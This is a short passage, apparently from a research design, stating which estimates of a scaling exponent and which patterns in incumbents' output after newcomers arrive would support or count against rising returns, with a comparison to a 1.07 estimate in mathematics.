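The results would be evidence for rising returns if the whole interval for α lay above 1 with both versions of the headcount, incumbents gained most where the most newcomers arrived, and those gains did not begin before the newcomers came. They would be evidence against rising returns if the whole interval lay below 1 or if incumbents produced less where newcomers were most numerous. Anything else would leave the question open, which is the most likely outcome if the true exponent is close to the 1.07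 that Dong and colleagues found in mathematics.
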